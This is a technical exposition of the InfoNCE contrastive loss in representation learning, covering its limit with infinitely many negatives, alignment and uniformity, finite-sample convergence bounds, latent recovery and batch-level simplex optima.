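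$$\log U_\mu(v)+h(v)-1-F(\mu),\qquad h(v)=\int\frac{G_t(u,v)}{U_\mu(u)}\,d\mu(u)$$

Here log U(v) is the moved mass's own contribution, and h(v) is its effect on the potential of all the other embeddings. Since μ is a minimiser, the rate can't be negative at any v. Its average over μ is zero, because log U averages to F(μ) and h averages to 1. So the rate is zero at every point of the support.

Now let v be a point of the support where the potential is highest, and call its value there $U_{\max}$. Since $U_\mu(u) \le U_{\max}$ on the support, replacing $U_\mu(u)$ with $U_{\max}$ in the denominator cannot increase h(v), so h(v) ≥ $U_\mu(v)/U_{\max}=1$. Setting the rate to zero then gives F(μ) ≥ log $U_{\max}$. But F(μ) is an average of log $U_\mu$ over the support, so it cannot exceed log $U_{\max}$, and it equals log $U_{\max}$ only if the potential is the same everywhere on the support.

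When the potential is constant, the average of the logarithm equals the logarithm of the average, so F(μ) is the logarithm of the mean Gaussian energy. The last section showed that this energy is at least c, and equals c only for the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution also has a constant potential, so its value of F is log c, and it is the only minimiser of F. If a perfectly uniform encoder exists, the minimisers of the second term are exactly the perfectly uniform encoders.

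### The place of the logarithm

Moving the logarithm outside the outer average gives the uniformity loss. Wang and Isola made this change because a function of pairs is simpler than a softmax and has the same minimisers. Moving the logarithm the other way, inside both averages, gives −t times the mean squared distance, which cannot tell two opposite points from the uniform distribution. Four arrangements on the circle show the effect at t = 1:

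| Arrangement on the circle | Outside both averages (uniformity loss) | Between them (InfoNCE limit) | Inside both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% at one point, 10% opposite | −0.194 | −0.308 | −0.720 |
| Half at each of two points 45° apart | −0.251 | −0.251 | −0.293 |
| Half at each of two opposite points | −0.675 | −0.675 | −2 |
| Uniform | −1.176 | −1.176 | −2 |

At least one average therefore has to come before the logarithm for the loss to penalise clusters whose mean is zero.

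The first two rows show a milder difference. The uniformity loss is lower for two equal clusters 45° apart than for the lopsided pair, while the InfoNCE limit is lower for the lopsided pair. The 10% of embeddings in the small cluster are far from almost everything. In the InfoNCE limit, each of them contributes its own logarithm, −2.15, and together they account for 70% of the total. In the uniformity loss, they contribute almost nothing because the large cluster dominates the average energy. By Jensen's inequality, the InfoNCE term is never higher than the uniformity loss, and the two are equal whenever the potential is constant on the support.

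So the two losses have the same minimisers, but their values and gradients differ elsewhere. An encoder trained with InfoNCE can improve the second term by moving a few embeddings far from the rest, which barely changes the uniformity loss that researchers later measure.

### One encoder may not be able to minimise both terms

Theorem 1 identifies the minimisers of each term separately. Their sum has a minimiser that is both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform only if a single encoder can be both. Koromilas and colleagues explicitly assume that such an encoder exists in a corollary about trained encoders. The assumption fails for every finite dataset, though only slightly for a large one.

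The positive pairs can cause a much larger conflict. Suppose the inputs are angles spread evenly around a circle, and each input's partner is the same angle rotated by a random amount of up to 20° in either direction. A perfectly aligned encoder has to give inputs within 20° of each other the same embedding. A chain of such inputs connects any two points on the circle, so the encoder has to give every input the same embedding, and its limiting loss at τ = 0.5 is 0.

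An encoder that maps each angle to itself is perfectly uniform. Its positive pairs have a mean cosine similarity of 0.980, which raises the alignment term 0.040 above its minimum. The limiting loss is −1.136, much lower than that of any perfectly aligned encoder. Giving up some alignment therefore lowers the loss here, but Theorem 1 doesn't determine how much to give up. *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann et al., 2021) describes this compromise for uniformly distributed latent variables. In that case the limiting loss is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the distribution of positive partners implied by the encoder matches the true one.

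### How quickly the finite loss approaches the limit

The three circle arrangements are simple enough for a direct check. The table gives the InfoNCE loss minus log M at τ = 0.5, with perfect alignment:

| M | All at one point | Two opposite points | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.356 | 0.239 |
| 2 | 0.405 | −0.058 | −0.254 |
| 16 | 0.061 | −0.584 | −1.018 |
| 256 | 0.004 | −0.669 | −1.166 |
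| ∞ | 0 | −0.675 | −1.176 |

The arrangements rank in the same order at every M in the table, but the uniform distribution's advantage over two clusters grows from 0.12 at M = 1 to 0.50 in the limit. For two clusters, the gap to the limit is 1.03 at M = 1, 0.62 at M = 2 and 0.006 at M = 256.

Two errors make up this gap, and they have opposite signs. The positive is still in the denominator, which raises the loss. And the loss takes the logarithm of an average over only M negatives, which lowers it. The logarithm curves downwards, so an average that comes out 10% too high raises it by 0.095, while one that comes out 10% too low lowers it by 0.105. Even though the average is right in expectation, its logarithm is on average too low. For large M, the two errors add up to

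$$\mathcal{L}-\log M-\mathcal{L}_\infty\approx\frac{1}{M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{f(x)^{\top}f(y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}-\frac{V(x)}{2Z(x)^2}\right]$$

where V(x) is the variance of $e^{f(x^-)^{\top}f(x)/\tau}$ over the negatives. For two clusters the first part is 1.96 and the second is 0.46, which gives a gap of 1.50/M, or 0.0059 at M = 256. The exact value there is also 0.0059.

Wang and Isola prove a slower rate, $O(M^{-1/2})$, using the fact that the slope of the logarithm is at most $e^{1/\tau}$ over the relevant range. The positive adds at most $e^{1/\tau}/M$ inside the logarithm, so it changes the loss by at most $e^{2/\tau}/M$. For the negatives, they bound the typical size of the error in the average, which shrinks as $M^{-1/2}$. This bound ignores the sign of the error, but overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel in expectation, leaving only the bias from the logarithm's curvature.

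Keeping track of that cancellation gives the faster rate. Whiteley, in *Similarity search generalisation in contrastive learning with InfoNCE loss*, proves that for every encoder, every M and every temperature,

$$-\log\left(1+\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{M}\right)\;\leq\;\mathcal{L}_\infty-\left(\mathcal{L}-\log M\right)\;\leq\;\frac{(e^{2/\tau}-1)^2}{8M}$$

The left side bounds the effect of the positive, and the right side bounds the bias. The bias bound comes from a second-order Taylor expansion of the logarithm, in which the first-order term averages to zero. Both sides shrink like 1/M. This is consistent with the original theorem, which gives O(M^(−1/2)) only as an upper bound on the error.

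The bounds also don't depend on the encoder, so an encoder that minimises the loss with M negatives has a limiting loss that exceeds the lowest possible value by at most the sum of the two bounds. If the loss could converge arbitrarily slowly for some encoders, the limiting loss of these minimisers might never approach its minimum as M grows.

### What the constants allow at practical temperatures

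Both proofs give constants that grow exponentially as the temperature falls. At τ = 0.07 and M = 65,536, the number of negatives in MoCo's queue, Wang and Isola's term $e^{2/\tau}/M$ is about 4 × 10⁷. The bounds in Whiteley have a better rate but, on one side, a much larger constant:

| τ | M | Most that the loss less log M can be above the limit | Most that it can be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 256 | 0.19 | 1.40 |
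| 0.5 | 16,382 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 0.07 | 65,536 | 17.5 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The bounds guarantee that the limit is a good approximation at τ = 0.5 with SimCLR's largest batch, but they are too loose to be useful at τ = 0.07. Whiteley also proves that the loss is at most 2/τ below the limit, or 28.6 at τ = 0.07. This bound replaces the last entry in the table but is still far larger than any difference between encoders that matters. Bringing the general bound down to 0.1 at that temperature would take about 8 × 10²⁴ negatives.

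Although an uninformative bound does not show that convergence is slow, part of the exponential growth is real. Whiteley constructs an example in which the embeddings fall into roughly $e^{1/\tau}$ equal groups, each at nearly a right angle to the others. At τ = 0.07 there are 1.6 million groups. A random negative almost never belongs to the anchor's group, but when it does, its exponential is so large that these rare negatives account for half of Z(x). With 65,536 negatives, about 96% of draws contain no negative from the anchor's group, and the average of the exponentials is then about 1 instead of 2. If the groups are exactly orthogonal, the resulting bias is 0.56. Exact orthogonality would require 1.6 million dimensions, so the example is weak evidence about real encoders, but it rules out a general bound that avoids the exponential.

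### The positive can dominate its own denominator

For a well-trained encoder, the larger error comes from the positive. Suppose an encoder is perfectly aligned and its embeddings are uniform in 128 dimensions. The formula for the uniform minimum gives Z, and the positive adds $e^{1/\tau}/M$ to it:

| τ | M | Average over negatives, Z | Contribution of the positive | Gap to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
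| 0.5 | 16,382 | 1.02 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
| 0.1 | 16,382 | 1.48 | 1.34 | 0.65 |
| 0.07 | 65,536 | 2.21 | 24.4 | 2.49 |

In the last row, the positive contributes eleven times as much as all 65,536 negatives together, so the limit is a poor approximation. Adding log M back to the limiting loss gives −2.40, which is impossible for InfoNCE because a cross-entropy cannot be negative. The actual loss is 0.087. The gap between these two values would fall to 0.1 only with about 7 million negatives.

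The pattern arises because, for perfectly aligned pairs, the positive's contribution is small only if $e^{1/\tau}$ is much less than M. So τ has to be well above 1/log M, which is 0.103 for M = 16,382 negatives and 0.090 for M = 65,536.

Imperfect alignment brings the loss closer to the limit. If every positive pair in the last row had a similarity of 0.77, the mean for the CIFAR-10 encoder in the last section, the gap would be 0.35. At a similarity of 0.5, it would be 0.009. So the loss converges quickly when the encoder aligns its pairs poorly, and more slowly as alignment improves.

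Removing the positive from the denominator eliminates this error. Yeh and colleagues (2022) proposed the resulting loss, called decoupled contrastive learning, and Whiteley shows that the left side of the bound then becomes zero. For the perfect encoder at τ = 0.07, only the bias from averaging over finitely many negatives remains. This bias is about 0.00003, so the average over the negatives had already converged.

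For any single draw, InfoNCE equals log(1 + $e^D$), where D is the decoupled loss. Its gradient is therefore the decoupled gradient multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability that the softmax assigns to the positive. In the limit, p goes to zero and the factor approaches 1. For the perfect encoder in the last row of the table, p is 92%, so each anchor's gradient points the same way as the decoupled one but is only 8% as large. With a finite number of negatives, InfoNCE therefore gives relatively more weight within a batch to anchors whose positives the encoder has not yet matched well.

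### Convergence of the gradients

Theorem 1 covers only the loss's values, but training uses its gradients, and two functions with nearly equal values can have very different slopes. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that the gradient of InfoNCE with respect to the encoder's weights also converges to the gradient of the limit. They assume that the similarity function is smooth and that the embeddings depend smoothly on the weights, with a bounded derivative. These assumptions let them exchange the limit with differentiation, just as the bounded exponentials let Wang and Isola exchange it with the expectation.

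Cai and colleagues also measured the convergence on synthetic data drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. They compared gradients from M negatives with a reference gradient from a very large batch, over 20 random seeds. As M grew, the direction of the gradients came closer to the reference and the relative error fell towards zero, both for cosine similarity on the sphere and for a Gaussian similarity in Euclidean space. They conclude that a moderate number of negatives can be enough in such controlled settings. The number needed depends on the temperature and on how closely the positives align, as the factor 1 − p shows.

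### The assumptions behind the theorem

The temperature has to stay fixed as M grows. If it fell faster than 1/log M, the positive's contribution would not vanish for well-aligned pairs, and the first step of the limit would fail.

The theorem requires the negatives to be independent draws from the data. In a SimCLR batch they come in pairs, because each of the other images supplies two augmented copies. Cai and colleagues leave out dependent negatives from the same batch, noting that they would need further assumptions. For a single anchor, the average over these pairs still converges to Z(x), because the other images are independent of one another, though it can fluctuate more for a given M. MoCo departs further from the theorem, since its average converges to the mean similarity between the current encoder's anchors and embeddings from earlier versions of the second encoder.

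Wang and Isola also assume that anchors, positives and negatives have the same marginal distribution. Whiteley considers this unrealistic because the usual random augmentations are not guaranteed to preserve the data distribution. The objection applies when the anchor is an original input and only the positive is augmented. SimCLR augments every image using the same random procedure, so the assumption holds if $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ means the distribution of augmented images.

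The formula for the limit still holds when anchors and negatives have different distributions, as Whiteley's version shows, but the result about uniform encoders does not carry over directly because the second term then measures the energy between two different distributions. On the circle at t = 1, for example, placing all anchors at one point and all negatives at the opposite point makes this term −4, far below the uniform distribution's −1.176. For image–text training, Cai and colleagues find that the limit contains a term that rewards a difference between the distributions of image and text embeddings, so the two distributions can stay apart even when matching pairs are close.

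Finally, the minimisation in Theorem 1 ranges over all measurable functions from inputs to the sphere, including those that a neural network could not represent or gradient descent could not find. Very different encoders can therefore reach the same minimum. For example, if an encoder is perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, we can cut the sphere into small pieces of equal size and shape and rearrange them at random. Positive pairs still coincide and the embeddings still cover the sphere evenly, so the limiting loss is unchanged, but inputs that were embedded close together may now be on opposite sides of the sphere.

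## Other readings of the same limit

A perfectly aligned, perfectly uniform encoder has the same limiting loss as a scrambled copy of it, so the formula alone does not determine what an encoder learns. Researchers have rewritten the formula's two terms in several ways, each with its own assumptions about the data, and some of these versions lead to conflicting conclusions about what the embeddings contain.

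### Spread as entropy

Wang and Isola point out that the second term of the limit is also an estimate of negative entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution on the sphere is, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. To estimate entropy from N embeddings, one can centre a smooth bump of probability on each embedding, average the bumps to get a density, and average the negative logarithm of that density over the same N embeddings.

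The bump here is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart on the sphere of the normal distribution. Its density at a point u is proportional to $e^{\kappa\mu^{\top}u}$, where μ is the centre and κ is the concentration. At κ = 0 it is uniform, and as κ grows it gathers around μ. With κ = 1/τ, the bumps contain the same exponentials as InfoNCE, and for a dataset of N inputs the second term becomes

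$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(x_i)^{\top}f(x_j)/\tau}\Big)=-\hat H+\log C$$

Here $\hat H$ is the estimated entropy, and C is the integral of the exponential over the sphere, which is the same for every encoder.

Because an encoder is deterministic, Wang and Isola also treat $\hat H$ as an estimate of the mutual information between an input and its embedding. This explains what they mean by saying that uniform embeddings preserve information. The older account used the mutual information between the embeddings of two views, which equals $H(f(x))-H(f(x)\mid f(y))$. Uniformity raises the first term, but alignment requires more than lowering the second. If one view in each pair is in colour and the other in grey, an encoder could put the grey view exactly opposite the colour one. Each embedding would then determine the other, so the second term would be as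 low as it can be, but the alignment loss would be 4, the worst possible value.

The second term is a crude estimate of entropy at practical settings. In 128 dimensions at τ = 0.07, a random draw from a bump has an average similarity of only 0.11 to the bump's centre, or an angle of about 84°. Yet the bump is so tall at its centre that, with 50,000 evenly spread embeddings, each embedding's own bump supplies about 94% of the estimated density at that embedding. Also, on a finite dataset of N inputs, the true mutual information between input and embedding is log N for any encoder that gives every input its own embedding, even if all the embeddings crowd into one small patch. The second term penalises that crowding, so it measures spread at the scale of the bumps rather than information itself.

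### Recovery of the factors behind the data

*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* adds the assumption that each input is x = g(z), where the latent z describes hidden factors such as an object's position and the lighting, and the generator g never maps two different latents to the same input. The latents are uniform on a unit sphere, here with the same dimension as the embeddings. The partner's latent $\tilde z$ follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution centred on the anchor's latent, so points closer to the anchor's latent are more likely, but any point on the sphere is possible.

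Write h(z) = f(g(z)) for the map from latents to embeddings. The encoder then implies its own distribution of partners:

$$q_h(\tilde z\mid z)=\frac{e^{h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)/\tau}}{\int e^{h(z)^{\top}h(z')/\tau}\,dz'}$$

The cross-entropy between the true distribution of partners and $q_h$ is the average of $-\log q_h$. The numerator of $q_h$ gives the alignment term of the limit, and the denominator gives the logarithm of an integral over the sphere. Since the latents are uniform, this integral is the sphere's area times an average over random inputs. So the limiting loss equals the cross-entropy minus the logarithm of the area, and the area does not depend on the encoder.

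A cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. If κ = 1/τ, they match when $h(z)^{\top}h(\tilde z)=z^{\top}\tilde z$ for all pairs of latents. A map that preserves every dot product is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection, so the best encoder recovers the latents up to such a map. When κ differs from 1/τ, embeddings of length 1 cannot match the distribution exactly, so the theorem allows a different common length.

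Positive pairs remain apart at this optimum. On the circle at τ = 0.5, with κ = 2, their mean similarity is 0.70 and the limiting loss is −0.572. A perfectly aligned encoder would have to collapse, as with the rotated angles in the last section, and its limiting loss would be 0. In 128 dimensions at τ = 0.07, the optimal mean similarity is only 0.11, as it was for the bumps, which have the same distribution. Trained encoders align their pairs much more closely. The SimCLR encoder with a mean similarity of 0.77 on CIFAR-10 would correspond to κ of about 240 in 128 dimensions, and a matching temperature of about 0.004. Real augmentations therefore do not fit the theorem's matched case at the usual temperatures.

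Zimmermann and colleagues tested how much such mismatches matter. They drew ten-dimensional latents, passed them through a random invertible network, and trained an encoder on the outputs. They then fitted a linear regression between the embeddings and the true latents and measured R², the share of variance explained. With all assumptions met, R² was 99.4%, compared with 67.0% for the raw inputs and 99.7% for an encoder trained on the true latents. When the data had κ = 10 but the loss implied κ = 1, R² was 99.9%. With non-uniform latents and a Laplace distribution of partners, it was still 99.0%.

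The assumptions are therefore sufficient but not necessary, at least for recovering the latents up to a linear map, which is all R² measures. Recovery failed when the latents were more concentrated overall than the partners were around their anchor, because positive pairs then look like random pairs. But in all these experiments, the partner could differ from the anchor in every latent direction.

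### When augmentation leaves some factors unchanged

*The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies how recovery changes when some factors always stay fixed. For example, cropping and recolouring a photograph of a dog never turns the dog into a cat. The paper's diversity condition requires that, for almost every anchor, the partner has a positive probability of falling in any region of latent space that has positive probability under the data. The von Mises–Fisher distribution meets this condition because its density is positive everywhere.

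To break it, they split the latents into a part u that both members of a pair share and a part v that augmentation changes. They proved that in this case some distorting map has a lower limiting loss than every rotation or reflection. The map shrinks v by a factor λ slightly below 1 and then restores the length to 1. For a positive pair, the similarity becomes

$$\frac{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lambda^2\,v^{\top}\tilde v}{\lVert u\rVert^2+\lambda^2\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

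If u and v have equal length and augmentation turns v by 60°, the similarity is 0.75 at λ = 1 and 0.776 at λ = 0.9. This improvement is proportional to 1 − λ when λ is close to 1. Uniformity worsens much less, because a faithful encoder is perfectly uniform and therefore minimizes the second term, so a small change has no first-order effect on that term.

The proof needs only a small distortion, but the best encoders are far more distorted. If u varies continuously, an encoder can ignore v and use u alone to spread the data almost evenly over the sphere, for example along a long curve that winds around the sphere. Positive pairs share u, so the encoder maps them to the same point. It comes close to minimising both terms at once, even though it discards v and places very different values of u close together.

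Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested the prediction with latents on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, at τ = 0.3. They used five generators, including a "spiral" that rotates points by an amount depending on their height and "patches" that rotates slices of the sphere separately. The table gives R² for a generic network, except in the last column, where the encoder's design mirrors the inverse of the generator:

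| Generator | All factors vary | One factor fixed | Fixed, corrected loss | Fixed, tailored encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Invertible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | n/a |
| Patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The spiral result in the third column varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.33. In a ten-dimensional version with a linear generator, fixing a single coordinate lowered R² from 0.97 to 0.02.

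A network that discarded the two varying coordinates and kept the fixed one would score about 0.33, since each coordinate carries a third of the variance. The scores were near 0.06, so the fixed coordinate was not linearly readable either. The final losses fit this explanation. With the identity generator, the generic network reached a loss of 5.71 and the tailored encoder 6.06. If each anchor had about 2,000 candidates, as the batch size suggests, a perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform encoder would have a loss of about 5.70. The generic network therefore came close to the optimal loss but recovered almost none of the latents. The tailored encoder recovered them despite its higher loss because its design ruled out most distortions.

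The corrected loss in the table draws its negatives only from inputs that share the anchor's u. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that rotations and reflections minimise the limit of this loss if κ = 1/τ. They are not the only minimisers, because rotating v by an angle that depends on u changes no similarity between inputs that share u. In real data, nobody can observe u. Further augmentations of the same image can replace these negatives, but this requires memory for M + 1 embeddings per anchor, and the loss no longer compares different images. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the correction mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

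The scores of 0.60 to 0.65 under the corrected loss suggest that it replaced one failure with another. An encoder that recorded only the direction of v, and nothing about u, would have an R² of 0.62. With 2,000 candidates, its loss would be about 6.69, the same loss that Zaliaduonis and colleagues report for the identity generator. Their sampling procedure favoured this outcome because it gave the partner's direction the same spread whatever the length of v, whereas in their theorem the spread depends on that length.

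They also trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with three encoders of about 11 million weights each: a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a fully connected network. Every encoder's probe accuracy was highest with the full set of augmentations, and the ResNet-18 was the most accurate under every set. Its lead over the fully connected network was moderate with all augmentations and much larger without cropping. These results agree with the theory but test it only weakly. None of the augmentations changes an image's class, so the diversity condition fails in every run, and a probe for the class does not measure whether the encoder recovered the other factors.

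### Search over unseen data

Whiteley relates the loss to similarity search, without assuming any latents and without first taking M to infinity. Suppose a user has a query z and M unseen items $\xi_1,\dots,\xi_M$. A softmax search returns item i with probability proportional to $e^{f(z)^{\top}f(\xi_i)/\tau}$, which becomes ordinary nearest-neighbour search as τ goes to zero. An ideal search would instead use the density ratio r(z, ξ), the number of times likelier ξ is as the query's partner than as a random draw from the data. Averaged over queries and items, the cross-entropy between the two searches differs from the InfoNCE loss with M negatives by at most

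$$\frac{4}{\tau M}\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(z,\xi)^2\right]+\log\left(1+\frac{e^{2/\tau}}{M}\right)$$

Minimising InfoNCE with many negatives therefore trains the encoder to imitate the ideal search on a collection of the same size. For the decoupled loss, which leaves the positive out of the denominator, the logarithmic term disappears and the remaining bound grows only like 1/τ as the temperature falls. The guaranteed distance to the infinite-negatives limit grows exponentially. At low temperatures, the search over M items can therefore describe the decoupled loss much better than the limit does. Whiteley constructs an example of this.

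The density ratio exists only if partners never fall in a region with zero probability under the data. This is the diversity condition with the two distributions swapped. If augmentation holds a continuous factor exactly fixed, both conditions fail, because the partner always lies in a slice of latent space that a random draw falls in with probability zero.

Even where the ratio exists, the bound can be too loose to use. Suppose the data are augmented views of N images and no view could come from two different images. The ratio is then N for two views of one image and 0 otherwise, so its mean square is N. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with M = 16,382 and τ = 0.5, the bound is about 625. The bound is this large because a random collection of 16,382 views contains another view of the query's image only about 1.3% of the time, so the ideal search usually has no match to find. The search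 account is more informative for data where many items could plausibly be partners of the same query.

The temperature limits how selective the softmax search can be. In a very large collection, the search can raise the probability of returning any group of items by at most a factor of $e^{2/\tau}$, which is 7.4 at τ = 1 and 55 at τ = 0.5.

Whiteley also bounds the gap between the training loss and the loss on new data. For inputs of a given size, the bound does not grow with M and shrinks as one over the square root of the number of training examples. But it grows with the number of weights, and Whiteley acknowledges that it could be vacuous for wide or deep networks.

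### Embeddings with normal coordinates

The Wasserstein measure of uniformity already used the fact that each coordinate of a uniform point on a high-dimensional sphere is close to normal. Any fixed number of coordinates are also close to jointly normal, so low-dimensional projections of uniform embeddings should be approximately Gaussian. Betser, Gofer and colleagues (2026) asked in *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* when InfoNCE leads to such embeddings even though alignment competes with uniformity.

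They first bound the alignment that an encoder can reach. Let η be the largest share of variance that the original image can explain in any function of an augmented view. If the embeddings have mean zero, as uniform ones do, the mean similarity of positive pairs is at most η. For example, if the original is standard normal and a view is A times the original plus independent noise that keeps the variance at 1, then η = A². For images, the bound may not restrict alignment at all, because η can equal 1. This happens when no crop of one group of images could also come from the remaining images, since the original then fully determines whether a view belongs to the group.

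Betser and colleagues then derive the Gaussian result in two ways. The first assumes that alignment plateaus during training, leaving only the uniformity term to minimise. The second adds a penalty that favours small norms and high entropy, with a weight that can vanish as the dimension grows. It also assumes that uniform embeddings can reach the alignment bound in high dimension. Neither derivation proves that gradient descent finds these embeddings.

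Their experiments tested each embedding coordinate for normality. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, 96.1% of coordinates passed the Anderson–Darling test after contrastive training, compared with 6.2% after training with labels. The pass rate was 96.8% for CLIP's image encoder and 0% for a ResNet-34 trained with labels. It was 97.0% for DINO, which does not train with InfoNCE, so normal coordinates are not specific to this loss. They are also weak evidence of uniformity, because every coordinate would still be close to normal if 256-dimensional embeddings filled only a randomly oriented 51-dimensional subspace.

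In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) imposed the Gaussian shape directly, without using negatives or fixing the length of the embeddings. The loss combines an alignment term with SIGReg, a penalty that projects a batch of embeddings onto random directions and compares each projection with a standard normal distribution. They proved that isotropic Gaussian embeddings, which have the same variance in every direction, uniquely minimise the worst-case risk on downstream tasks. They tested the method on more than 60 architectures with up to 1.8 billion parameters.

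Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the penalty and the target. They built batches of 256 embeddings that occupied only 32 of their 64 dimensions, and the test behind SIGReg accepted 90% of these batches as Gaussian. More random directions did not help the test reject them, but larger batches did.

An isotropic Gaussian requires directions uniform on the sphere, lengths that follow a particular distribution concentrated near √m, and independence between length and direction. Their objection to this target is that the alignment term conflicts with the independence. The term measures squared distances, so shortening the embeddings of images whose views disagree lowers it. Ambiguous images, which tend to lie between classes, therefore get shorter embeddings.

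On ImageNet-100, SIGReg reached a probe accuracy of 78.9%. Using separate penalties for directions, lengths and independence gave 80.0%, and dropping the independence penalty raised this to 81.0%. These results are evidence against a full Gaussian target but not against uniform directions, which the most accurate version still encourages. InfoNCE fixes every length at 1, so its loss avoids the conflict over lengths.

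### Where the predictions differ

The accounts differ most clearly about the factors that augmentation changes. If partners can vary in every direction, the recovery theorem implies that a linear regression can predict these factors from the embedding. If some factors stay fixed and carry enough variation to fill the sphere, the best encoder discards the changing ones. Wang and Isola consider this a benefit because they regard the changing factors as noise, but it would be a defect for a task that depends on colour. One could test an image encoder by trying to predict the crop position or colour shift from its embeddings.

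The entropy and Gaussian accounts describe only the overall distribution of the embeddings, so they can't be used to predict which factors survive. Scrambling a uniform encoder changes neither its entropy nor the normality of its coordinates. Betser and colleagues trained a linear encoder on sparse binary vectors, for which no invertible map to Gaussian latents exists. The share of coordinates that passed the normality test rose from 30% before training to 97% after 100 epochs, so an encoder can produce Gaussian embeddings without having recovered any Gaussian factors.

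## What the loss minimises with finitely many negatives

Training always uses finitely many negatives, so we need to distinguish the batch loss, the expected loss at M negatives, and the limiting loss. The batch loss depends on the embeddings in one batch, and gradient descent uses its gradient at each step. The expected loss at M negatives is the batch loss averaged over all the batches that training could draw. The gradient of the batch loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so training minimises the expected loss, as Koromilas and colleagues stress. The limiting loss is the limit of the expected loss minus log M as M grows. Two SimCLR runs with batches of 256 and 8,192 images therefore minimise different functions, neither of which is the limiting loss.

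### The optimum for a single batch

Write a batch as N positive pairs of unit vectors, $(u_1,v_1),\dots,(u_N,v_N)$. In the simplest version of InfoNCE, the negatives for the anchor $u_i$ are the partners $v_j$ of the other anchors, so M = N − 1 and the batch loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\neq i}e^{(u_i^{\top}v_j-u_i^{\top}v_i)/\tau}\Big)$$

Koromilas and colleagues average this loss with a copy that swaps the roles of u and v. They proved that when N is at most m + 1, the average is minimised exactly when the two members of each pair coincide and the N resulting points are the corners of a regular simplex, meaning that all points are equally far apart and sum to zero. For N = 2, 3 and 4, the simplex is a pair of opposite points, an equilateral triangle and a regular tetrahedron. The minimisers do not depend on the temperature. SimCLR's loss, which also uses the other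 views $u_j$ as negatives, has the same minimisers.

The proof replaces the exponents with their average. The function log(1 + Σeˣ) is convex in its exponents, so this replacement can only lower the loss. The batch loss is therefore at least $\log(1+(N-1)e^{a/\tau})$, where a is the average, over all anchors and negatives, of the negative's similarity minus the positive's. If the positives coincide, their similarity is 1, and the average similarity of the negatives is

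$$\frac{\lVert u_1+\dots+u_N\rVert^2-N}{N(N-1)}\;\geq\;-\frac{1}{N-1}$$

An eigenvalue argument shows that separating the positives cannot lower *a*. The loss reaches the bound only if the vectors sum to zero and every negative has similarity −1/(N − 1), which is the definition of a regular simplex.

For three pairs on the circle, an equilateral triangle minimises the loss, with a similarity of −1/2 between different pairs. At τ = 0.5, this loss is log(1 + 2e⁻³) ≈ 0.095. Three corners of a square give a higher loss of 0.175, because the middle point is only 90° from each of the others.

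### Why a dataset cannot copy the optimum of each batch

A simplex with N corners needs N − 1 dimensions, so in 128 dimensions the theorem covers batches of up to 129 pairs. The larger obstacle is that different batches share images. Suppose a dataset has four images, the embeddings lie on a circle, and every batch contains three of the four. Each batch alone would have the lowest loss if its embeddings formed an equilateral triangle, but four points on a circle cannot all be 120° apart.

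One compromise is to place the images at the corners of a triangle, with two images sharing a corner. Two of the four possible batches are then optimal, but in the other two, two negatives coincide, and the average loss is 0.303. Placing the images at the corners of a square gives a loss of 0.175 in every batch, which is much lower on average even though no batch is optimal.

If the embedding space has enough dimensions for a simplex of the whole dataset, that simplex minimises the average. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) attributes this result to Cho and colleagues (2024), with the condition that training optimises over all possible batches. The condition matters because if training always grouped the same images together, each group could form its own simplex, and images from different groups could coincide. In three dimensions, the simplex for the four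 images would be a tetrahedron, with a loss of 0.130 in every batch of three. For a dataset as large as ImageNet, no such simplex exists in 128 dimensions.

### One negative is almost enough

For the expected loss, Wang and Isola have a second theorem, about the opposite extreme from the limit. It states that with a single negative (M = 1), if encoders exist that are both perfectly aligned and perfectly uniform, they are exactly the minimisers. With one negative, the loss is

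$$\mathcal{L}(f;\tau,1)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{(s^--s^+)/\tau}\right)\right]$$

where s⁺ is the anchor's similarity to its partner and s⁻ its similarity to the negative. Raising s⁺ to 1 lowers the loss for every draw, so alignment is best as long as it doesn't worsen the spread. What remains is a mean energy between random pairs, as in the uniformity loss, but with the kernel $k(r)=\log(1+e^{-r/(2\tau)})$, where r is the squared distance.

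To show that the uniform distribution minimises this energy, Wang and Isola rely on a known condition, that the successive derivatives of −k′ alternate in sign. This step fails. With x = r/(2τ), −k′ is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}=\frac12-\frac{x}{4}+\frac{x^3}{48}-\dots$$

and the cubic term makes the third derivative positive near zero, where the condition requires it to be negative.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the theorem could still be true. A regular pentagon on the circle shows that it isn't. The table gives the loss at τ = 0.5 when all positive pairs coincide and an equal share of the data sits at each point:

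| Arrangement on the circle | M = 1 | M = 2 | Limiting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite points | 0.3556 | 0.6348 | −0.675 |
| Square | 0.2413 | 0.4440 | −1.132 |
| Pentagon | 0.2388 | 0.4388 | −1.167 |
| Uniform | 0.2394 | 0.4394 | −1.176 |

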